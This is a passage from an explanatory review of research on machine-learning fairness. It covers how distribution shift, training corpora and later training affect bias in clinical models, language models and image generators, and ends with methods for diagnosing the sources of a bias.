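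Their second study used intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III and a model that predicted from first-day records whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units, then tested it on others from those units and on 10,442 patients in two heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the heart units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but comparing only the size of that gap would miss a change in who was worse served. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served in the general units and among the better-served in the heart units.

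The researchers also adjusted the model to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but it rose to 11.4 in the heart units.

### Does fairness at one hospital predict fairness at others?

These studies followed a few models. Yang and colleagues, whose chest X-ray experiments linked group information to unequal error rates, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. The models covered four tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. To find out whether the fairest models at one hospital were also the fairest elsewhere, they tested the models on a combination of five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

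In the Boston data, models trained in the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The better methods for discouraging shortcuts nearly closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Models that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's fairness gap across age groups in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair in the other hospitals. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

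One of their examples shows how a gap can appear. A model trained on CheXpert, a Californian dataset, to recognise X-rays with no disease had almost the same false positive rate for men and women, a difference of 0.1 points. A false positive here means telling a sick person that nothing is wrong. On the Boston data the difference was 3.2 points. The rate had risen by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women. Yang and colleagues break down every such change in this way:

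new gap = old gap + (change for one group − change for the other)

A model that is fair to two groups stays fair in a new population only if the change affects its performance equally for both. Even if a developer eliminates the performance gap between the groups in the original population, a gap can appear in the new one.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules a hospital could use to choose among models with acceptable accuracy when it cannot test them on future patients. They measured each choice against the fairest model they could have picked using the new data. On average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representations contained the least information about group membership came closer to the fairest model than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston.

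This makes sense if group information supports shortcuts. In the earlier example, where 90% of the sick were men, a model that relies on sex fails wherever the disease is split differently between men and women. But the 42 combinations share the same models and only five outside datasets, so they are far from independent tests. There is even less evidence on race, because only one of the five datasets records it. Removing group information can also discard a real risk factor, such as sex in breast cancer.

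### Shift over time

The population a model is used on can change over time, even in the same place. Ding and colleagues trained an income model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity gap by race hardly changed. Models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

This may be partly because demographic parity ignores the true outcomes. If wages rise and more people with the same job and education earn over $50,000, a fixed model becomes less accurate, but the share of each group that it predicts to be high earners stays the same.

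National averages can also hide local changes. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) trained models on 2014 data from individual states and reused them on 2018 data. They found that the shift could increase violations of demographic parity while reducing accuracy.

Over longer periods, social change does not necessarily narrow the gaps. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained and tested on 1994 data with one trained and tested on 2018 data. The 2018 data covered about 32 times as many people. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in 1994 and 14.8 in 2018. Both models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, but about three-quarters of people earned less than that in 1994, when it was a much higher income, so the two gaps concern different parts of the income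 distribution.

The longest test in medicine is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. They then measured errors by race and sex every three months from 2014 to 2023. They found "fairness drift", a change over time in the gaps between groups, in both the original models and versions they kept up to date.

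Davis and colleagues updated each model whenever its predicted risks stopped matching actual outcomes in the whole population. They updated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for returns to hospital six times. The updates affected overall performance more than fairness. When a gap between groups had begun to drift, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gap worse. An update could also widen a gap that had been stable.

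This may be partly because only about 9% of the operations were on women, so an update that corrects the average mostly corrects the predictions for men. The small number of women also made the results for women noisy. Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not adjust for its many comparisons, so it is better evidence that fairness can drift than of how often it does.

Sudden events can cause larger changes. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic. The hospital then temporarily switched it off. In lending, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the equal opportunity gap by race ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years. The changes were greatest in 2020 and 2021, but the researchers had added simulated recession conditions to those years, so the figures do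 not show how real lenders' models performed.

### Fair training for the wrong correlation

A developer can train a model to satisfy a fairness requirement, such as demographic parity, as well as fit the labels. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a requirement may fail when the correlation between group and outcome changes.

Suppose a lender can tell exactly who will repay. In the training data, 40 of 100 applicants in group 0 repay, as do 80 of 100 in group 1. To satisfy demographic parity, the lender approves 60 applicants in each group. In group 0, it approves all 40 who repay and 20 of the 60 who default. In group 1, it approves only 60 of the 80 who repay. The approval rates are equal, but 40 of the 200 decisions are wrong.

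The lender then applies the same rule in a town where 60 of every 100 applicants in each group repay. For every 100 applicants in group 0, it approves all 60 who repay and a third of the 40 who default, or about 73. In group 1, it approves three-quarters of the 60 who repay, or 45.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: repay | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Training data: approved | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
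| New town: repay | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| New town: approved | 73 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The rule now has a demographic parity gap of 28 points and still makes about 28 mistakes. With no fairness requirement, the lender would have approved exactly the 60 people in each group who repay, with no gap and no mistakes. The requirement compensated for a difference in repayment that does not exist in the new town. (Enforcing fairness may sometimes help to correct a shift, but here it causes the damage.)

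Roh and colleagues measure the connection between group and outcome with the ordinary correlation coefficient. When both are yes-or-no variables, it is

[P(Y=1, A=1) · P(Y=0, A=0) − P(Y=1, A=0) · P(Y=0, A=1)] / √[P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · P(A=1) · P(A=0)]

In the lending example, the correlation between group and repayment falls from 0.41 to 0. If the group sizes and the overall repayment rate stay the same, this correlation is proportional to the difference between the groups' base rates. The larger that difference, the more accuracy a model has to lose to reach demographic parity. A model trained to reach parity where the correlation is high therefore loses accuracy that it may not need to lose where the correlation is low.

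The correlation also limits how nearly a model can satisfy two measures at once. If a model meets both demographic parity and equalised odds to within a tolerance ε, then in each group

(difference in base rates) × |true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ 2ε

If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, ε must be at least 0.12 when base rates differ by 40 points, but it can be as low as 0.03 when they differ by 10 points. Equalised odds alone has no such limit, because a perfect model satisfies it whatever the correlation. However, Roh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulations with imperfect models.

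One remedy is to resample the training data so that the correlation between group and outcome matches that of the new population before applying fair training. In one test on artificial data, the new population had a tenth of the original correlation. Fair training alone left a disparity of 0.108, measured as the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. Resampling first reduced it to 0.003. On the Compas data, with the correlation halved, resampling reduced the disparity only from 0.038 to 0.027, which is within the variation between runs.

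The method requires the outcomes and group membership of some people in the new population. The researchers found that a modest sample could be enough. Using 1,000 census records from the 2010s, they estimated the difference between men's and women's rates of high income as 0.140, when the true figure was 0.147. A bank would have to wait longer for outcomes, because it learns who repays only after it has made the loans, and it would have none for the applicants it rejected.

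### What can anyone guarantee?

No method can guarantee fairness in every possible population, because a new population could differ from the training population in any way. Each guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about what stays fixed.

Asiaee and Aryan assume that people with a given outcome and group have the same distribution of inputs as before. Equalised odds then carries over, and a developer can estimate a group's new base rate without knowing anyone's outcome:

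base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

When the hospital model begins to flag 34% of group 1, the estimated base rate is (34 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 40%, which is correct. The developer can then use the updated base rates to choose new thresholds that restore demographic parity.

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, assume instead that P(Y | X, A) stays fixed. The standard method under this assumption multiplies each training example by a weight:

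weight = P_use(x, a) / P_train(x, a)

Suppose the inputs show whether a person's signs are mild or severe. Among the sick people of group 1 at hospital A, half have mild signs. In group 1 as a whole, the ratio of people with mild signs to people with severe signs is four times as high at hospital B as at hospital A. Giving people with mild signs four times the weight in hospital A's data yields a true positive rate of (4 × 60% + 95%) / 5, or 67%, which is the correct figure for hospital B and requires no diagnoses from there.

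The method fails if hospital A has no patients of some kind that hospital B treats. If it has only a few, the estimate depends heavily on them, as is usual with reweighting. Rezaei and colleagues therefore train a model against the least favourable outcomes consistent with the training data, and penalise unfairness among the new people. On German credit data, two existing methods that had equalised men's and women's true positive rates in the training data generally became less fair as the shift grew.

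A developer cannot tell which assumption is right from data without outcomes. At hospital B, the developer sees only that more people in group 1 have mild signs. If P(Y | X, A) has stayed fixed, the true positive rate has fallen to 67%. If the sick and the healthy each show the same mix of signs as before and only the base rate has changed, the true positive rate is still 77.5%. To choose between the assumptions, the developer needs diagnoses from hospital B or medical knowledge about why its patients differ.

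Chen, Raab and colleagues do not ask what kind of shift has occurred, but how large it could be. For each group g, they assume an upper limit B_g on the distance between the old and new distributions. They then look for the worst gap that any population within those limits could produce. If the gap cannot grow faster than a rate L_g as group g's distribution moves, then

new gap ≤ old gap + L₀ · B₀ + L₁ · B₁

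For severe and mild cases, we can measure the distance as the change in the severe share of a group's sick people. That share changes by 0.3 in each group, from 50% to 80% in one and from 50% to 20% in the other. The true positive rate changes by 0.35 per unit of distance, so the gap can be at most 0 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 21 points. The actual gap is also 21 points because the groups moved in opposite directions, which is the worst case. A developer who knew nothing about how detection depends on severity would have to assume a change of 1 per unit, and could promise only that the gap would not exceed 60 points.

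The guarantee depends on the limits B₀ and B₁, which a developer has to estimate from data on the new population or guess from past changes. A cautious guess can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

More recent work tries to remove the need to know the new population in advance. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability when the mix of groups changes. A model trained to be stable has a guarantee that covers every mix of groups it might meet. This would suit a hospital that expects to treat more women, but the model was unfair at hospital B because of a change in how ill the patients within each group were, not a change in the mix of groups.

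## Do the same sources explain bias in models trained on web text and images?

A hospital's model predicts one outcome, usually for patients whose sex and age are recorded. A language model such as GPT-4 first learns to predict the next word of a passage from the words before it, a stage called pre-training. The passages total billions or trillions of words, mostly from the public web. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from web pictures and their captions.

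For a language model, the target Y is the next word, so there is no single "positive" outcome from which to calculate a true positive rate. Web text also rarely comes with information about its writer, so the protected attribute A is usually missing. Researchers instead measure how much worse a model performs in some groups' languages or dialects, and which jobs or character traits it associates with each group.

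After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, then on pairs of answers ranked by quality, and often on tasks whose answers a program can check. These stages use much less data than pre-training but can change the model's behaviour considerably, so a bias in the finished product may come from any of them.

As before, a dialect that supplies one word in a thousand gets only a thousandth of the weight in training.

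### Whose writing is in the corpus?

C4 is a corpus of 365 million English documents, filtered from an April 2019 snapshot of the web archive Common Crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that 51% of its pages came from servers in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The true imbalance may be smaller, because many websites use servers abroad.

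C4's creators also dropped every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In samples of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

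The word list explains only part of why African American English is scarce in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the final corpus, and its share would have been only about 0.11% without the list, which removed 42% of documents in that dialect and about 8% of all documents. Other filters may have removed more of the dialect, and the dialect model, which was built from tweets, may misclassify longer documents. C4 is old, but *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports similar shares for major datasets, from 0.007% to 0.18% of documents.

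### How far does performance fall?

*DEPART* (2026) compares models' accuracy across languages on multiple-choice tests. After allowing for differences between models and between tests, a typical language scored 8 to 9 percentage points above or below the average. Language characteristics, including script and family, accounted for about 79% of this variation on tests of language understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning.

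These figures predict the gaps but do not show what causes them. Languages that resemble English may also have more text on the web, so a developer cannot use the result to estimate how much extra text would help.

The gap can be far larger for a dialect's vocabulary. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) reports a test of whether language models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, in Germany. They were right 4.2% of the time on average, and the best model was right 6.3% of the time. The same models defined 87% of English words correctly. Some of that difference may come from the models handling English better than German in general. Still, a model can learn a local word only from text that contains it, even if it can learn shared grammar from other people's writing.

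### Judging people by their dialect

A model can process a dialect accurately and still associate its speakers with negative traits. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-4. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of different adjectives as the next word. A second test used unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

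The dialect served as a proxy for race, which the prompts never mentioned. The adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The researchers then used the tweets as defendants' statements in imaginary trials. The models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In trials for first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Real courts don't decide cases on one tweet, so these figures show the direction of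 the bias but not how often it would change a real decision.

Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' bias against African American English was not fully explained by a general penalty for dialects or for departures from standard grammar. Larger models in their study predicted text in African American English more accurately but showed stronger negative associations with it, so better performance on a dialect doesn't imply fairer treatment of its speakers.

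Follow-up work still finds this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of such tweets on a numerical scale. The bias was stronger when a model compared both versions of a tweet than when it rated each separately. This matters for hiring, where an employer might ask a model to compare applicants directly.

### Can researchers trace a bias to the corpus?

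Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of African American English, but they did not test this explanation. Most companies keep their training data private, so researchers who want to trace a bias to its source use models whose training data is public.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B, an open language model, and its training corpus, Dolma. They counted how often 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as words for men and women, then generated more than three million texts about those occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in the corpus. The gender skew in texts from the base model (before any later training) correlated strongly with the skew in the corpus.

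The base model's texts were also more one-sided than the corpus. On average, the more common gender accounted for about 75% of the gendered mentions of an occupation in the corpus and 85% of the gendered texts the model generated. Part of this increase may come from how the texts were counted, because the researchers discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders.

However, a model can pick up the overall bias in its training data without copying the gender frequencies of individual words. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech into languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish. None of them closely followed how often each term was masculine or feminine in their training data, but the data's overall lean towards masculine forms still influenced them. They seem to have learned a general preference more than the pattern for each term.

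Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of models at different stages of training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. To measure how strongly two words go together in the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information:

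PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v))]

Suppose "nurse" occurs in 1% of passages and "she" in 10%. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.1% of passages. If they actually occur together in 0.3%, the ratio of actual to expected is 3 and the PMI is log 3. A PMI of zero means no association.

The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly where the corpus associated a group more strongly with the stereotyped word. This correlation appeared within the first 2,000 training steps and grew as the model learned to predict ordinary text. In a version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training. The timing fits the idea that models learn stereotypes along with other patterns of word use, but other features of the text could produce the same correlation.

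Researchers can test the cause directly only by changing the corpus and retraining the model. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 different billion-parameter models that differed only in their pre-training data. Removing Reddit text moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both of their tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. On one test, models trained on two corpora separately scored 61.0% and 61.9% overall, while a model trained on a mixture that was three-quarters the second corpus scored 63.5%. On the other test, keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

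Chance could explain many of these changes. Among ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random starting points, overall scores on that second test varied by 3.9 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The comparison of corpora used only one model per corpus, so although the experiment is well designed to show cause and effect, it gives little guidance on what to remove from the training data. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pre-training, although the alternative corpora they tested mostly left the same pattern of stereotypes in place.

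### Do image generators exaggerate the skew in their data?

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in a web dataset of captioned pictures. The software labelled 42% of them as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Compared with their overall share of the pictures, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected, people labelled Black about one and a half times as often, and people labelled White 22% less often.

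One study took more than 2,000 words for social roles and compared the share of women in the pictures matching each word with the gender skew of two kinds of model, CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained 60–70% of the variation in the models' skew. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people matched the words.

A good fit does not tell us whether a generator exaggerates the skew. If one doubled every occupation's distance from an even split, a straight line would still fit perfectly. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore measured the difference in skew itself:

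amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 62 occupations with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". In one example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and four prompts was 12.6 points, which seemed to confirm earlier reports that the model exaggerates gender skew.

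But more than half the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, presumably because a female mechanic seemed more worth pointing out. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. At those rates, about 6 women and 56 men have captions without a gender word, so women are only 10% of the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. A generator that exactly reproduced the proportions in those pictures would seem to halve the share of women in the training data.

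The researchers then repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure understates amplification because many of those captions specified the gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained for two of the four original prompts, and the study covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are much older than current generators.

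Most of the apparent amplification thus came from a distribution shift between captions and prompts, whereas the extra skew in the classifiers discussed earlier came from a cut-off. A user who types "engineer" and gets nine men in every ten pictures still sees a skewed result, whatever its cause. To reduce the shift, Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

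### Users and tasks that the training data hardly cover

People's writing can also differ from the text in the corpus. C4, for example, contains little text by speakers of Nigerian English, and their share of the corpus is smaller than their share of the world's English speakers. A performance gap for them could therefore come from too few examples or from distribution shift.

*DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models on conversations in several varieties of English. Even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, struggled to identify dialects and write in them. The paper argues that a model must be able to tell whether a user speaks Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English to understand their request reliably. The test doesn't show this, since people often understand a speaker whose accent they can't place. A better measure of the harm would be how often users of each dialect get a wrong or unhelpful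 answer.

The data for later training can also have gaps. Developers often train a reward model on ranked answers to predict which answer people would prefer, then use it to score the language model's output during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English. If a reward model scores such text too low, further training will steer the language model away from it.

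The size and direction of the bias depend on the task. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) measured the difference between reward models' scores for standard English and for dialect. The gap was largest for questions about algorithms, was not statistically significant for mathematics, and reversed for logic and planning. An average over all four tasks would hide these differences.

### Does later training remove bias or hide it?

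Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03) when only the dialect suggested it. The two models may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits a distribution shift in which feedback on explicit statements about race has little effect on judgements about dialect.

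Later training can change the overall balance between men and women in the occupations a model describes but preserve the stereotypes. Thaler and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 7B mentioned women too rarely, while the version trained on ranked answers over-represented them in most occupations but still showed relatively few women in manual trades. The preferred answers in the ranking data were less male-dominated than the rejected ones, which may explain the change, though nobody tested this by retraining the model without that data.

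In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3, at each stage of training. They asked it for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after fine-tuning on example conversations, 2.8 times as high after training on ranked answers, and 3.1 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers.

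Multiplying the odds by the same number leaves the occupations in the same order by share of women. If the base model made 30% of engineers and 1% of carpenters women, odds 3.1 times as high would raise those shares to about 57% and 3%. Most of the 15 occupations ended up with a higher share of women in the stories than in the American workforce, but the most male-dominated ones did not.

Word counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain this change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. When Gadhia and colleagues did state the worker's gender, later training made stories about men considerably more varied in content, but stories about women gained less variety after the first stage and showed no significant gain after the next two.

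Yahia and colleagues looked for the stereotypes inside the models, using a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, and save the numbers that each layer computes, known as activations.
2. Add random noise to the words that name the group, which disrupts the model's preference between the sentences.
3. Put back one saved activation and measure how much of the original preference returns.

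They then exchanged activations between base models and their fully trained versions. An activation from one version restored the preference in the other about as well as that model's own activation did. This is causal evidence that later training left the internal basis of the stereotypes largely intact. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

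These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. The test also compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared sentences. A model that still gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability may seldom write anything like it when replying to a user.

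## How can one tell which source is at work?

Suppose a hospital's model finds 80% of the men who have a disease but only 60% of the women who have it. Several problems could produce this gap of 20 percentage points. The training data may include too few women. The model may treat being male as evidence of illness because most recorded cases were men. Doctors may have missed the disease in many women, so the model learned to miss it too. Or the women at this hospital may arrive with milder signs than the women in the training data. Adding more women to the training data is a good remedy only if there were too few of them.

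### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, whose journal version appeared in 2024, sort the causes with graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. They write about medical images. In their basic graph, a patient's true condition, Z, produces the signs of disease in the image, X_Z, and leads to the label, Y. The protected attribute, A, produces other features of the image, X_A, such as skin colour. If the graph has no other arrows, X_A adds nothing to what the signs of disease reveal about the label:

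P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Jones and colleagues call a dataset biased if this equation fails, which happens when something links A to Z, to X_Z or to Y.

| Difference between groups | Link in the graph | Medical example | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how common the condition is | A to Z | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, which distorts how common a disease appears among them | More data, resampling, or removing group information |
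| Presentation: how the condition looks | A to X_Z | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, so the disease looks more advanced there | Better data |
| Annotation: how people or programs label it | A to Y | Software takes X-ray labels from doctors' reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another | Relabelling everyone by one standard |

Each of these examples has a harmless counterpart with the same kind of link. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs. Doctors may properly consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis. In such cases, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training that minimizes average loss.

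To separate fair links from unfair ones, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will work and asking whether the link would still exist there. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, but unequal access to a clinic would no longer affect who appears in the records. One cannot answer this question from the data, because fair and unfair links can produce the same observations. Answering it requires medical knowledge and, as they acknowledge, an ethical judgement.

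The framework describes what a perfect model would learn from a dataset, so it leaves out errors caused by too few examples. A real dataset can also contain several of these links at once.

### Five tests

A developer can narrow down the causes with five tests.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plot each group's error against the number of training examples | The gap shrinks as examples are added | Too few examples |
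| | The curves level off and a gap remains | Different presentation, label bias or less informative inputs |
| | The gap widens | The model is learning a correlation between group and outcome |
| Predict the protected attribute from the inputs | Prediction is close to chance | A group shortcut is unlikely |
| | Prediction is accurate | A shortcut is possible, and label bias could affect one group alone |
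| Break the correlation between group and outcome | Overall accuracy falls on balanced test data, or the gap shrinks after retraining on balanced data | The model relied on the correlation |
| Test at a second site | The gap changes | Distribution shift, or a fault in one site's test data |
| Have experts relabel a sample | The old labels are wrong more often in one group | Label bias |

The learning curve shows how much of the gap comes from variance, the part of the error that more examples can reduce. But it measures error against the recorded labels. If those labels mark half the sick women as healthy, the error curve for women can fall steadily while the model learns to repeat that mistake.

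Testing how well a model can predict the attribute helps to interpret the other results. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to recognise groups in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then changed the labels of 25% of one group's positive cases to negative and trained models to detect disease. Where the AUC for group membership was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Where groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy, which fits what Ceccon and colleagues found with strong proxies.

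Label bias can be present even when the AUC is low, and it can harm both groups when proxies are weak, as in the loan example. A high AUC in a trained model's representations also does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), the early layers contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Label bias can itself make a model's representations of two groups more distinct, according to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, so it helps to test the raw inputs as well.

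In the earlier example, men were 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Breaking that correlation with a test set where half the sick and half the healthy are men lowers the accuracy of a model that follows sex alone from 90% to 50%, while a model that follows the sign stays at 80%. Balancing the test set does not change either sex's true positive rate, so the developer has to retrain the model on balanced data to find out whether the correlation caused the gap between those rates.

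The size of the correlation is a poor substitute for this test. In Brown and colleagues' chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average only 3 years older than the others, yet the researchers detected an age shortcut. They found no significant shortcut for acne, although patients with acne were on average 19 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. When the test is negative, they suggest looking for differences in how the condition appears, in label quality and in missing data.

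Testing at a second site works best when each hospital's model is tested on the other's patients. If only one model shows a gap, and shows it at both hospitals, this suggests that the gap comes from that model's training data. If both models show a gap at only one hospital, this suggests that it comes from that hospital's test images, test labels or mix of cases, as with the collapsed lungs in Weng and colleagues' study. If both models show a gap at both hospitals, the cause could be biological, but it could also be labelling software that both hospitals use.

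The sample for relabelling should include both positively and negatively labelled people from each group, and the experts should not see the old labels. Checking only people labelled positive would not reveal cases that the original labels missed.

Automatic diagnosis can mislead when a gap has more than one cause. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents a program that attributes a gap either to a model's reliance on misleading proxies or to wrong labels. On simulated patients, it gave the right answer in all 144 cases with one cause or none. In the 48 runs with both causes, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27. When the researchers gave it the wrong proxies to check, it reported no material problem in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12, although the model was at fault every time.

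*On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) estimates how a fairness gap would change if a training example had a different label, came from another group or had different features. The method uses the model's gradients to estimate how a small change in the data would alter the model, so it avoids retraining for every change. To change a person's group, it needs a second network to predict what that person's record would have looked like in the other group. It also measures the gap on validation data, so if those labels are biased, it may lead to the wrong repair.

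### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that a developer can calculate from a dataset without a separate, unbiased test set. They call the result a Data Bias Profile. Group 0 is the advantaged group and group 1 is the disadvantaged one.

The *representation difference* compares their sizes:

representation difference = P(A = 0) − P(A = 1)

The *separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains a model on part of the data and scores the rest. Let AUC(g, h) be the probability that a random positive case from group g scores higher than a random negative case from group h. Then

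separation difference = ½ · [AUC(0, 1) − AUC(1, 0) + AUC(0, 0) − AUC(1, 1)]

A high value means that the model separates positive from negative cases less well when the positive ones come from group 1. The third measure is the *proxy strength* from their earlier experiments, where h is the classifier that predicts group membership:

proxy strength = P(h(X) is higher for a random member of group 1 than for one of group 0)

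When Ceccon and colleagues removed people, flipped labels or added a proxy, the measure matched to that change generally rose and the other two stayed fairly stable. The exception was the Compas data, where flipping labels barely raised the separation difference.

These experiments show that the measures respond to damage in a known dataset, but a high value in a new dataset does not necessarily mean damage. In the 90% example, every diagnosis is correct, so there is no label bias. But if the inputs reveal sex, every man scores higher than every woman, so AUC(0, 1) is 1 and AUC(1, 0) is 0. Within each sex the AUC is 0.8, so the separation difference is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

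The representation difference has a similar weakness, because a group can be small in the data when it is also small in the population. The value is 0.78 for the Folktables employment data, where 89% of people are white. Ceccon and colleagues suggest judging it against the target population. The measure also ignores the total number of examples, so it is the same for a hundred people as for a million in the same proportions.

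The profile covers only three kinds of bias and two groups at a time. It also has no thresholds to separate mild from serious bias, so for now it is most useful for comparing datasets.

### How noisy is a measured gap?

Before looking for the cause of a gap, a developer should check that it is not just chance. If a test set contains 40 sick women and the true positive rate is 80%, the standard error is

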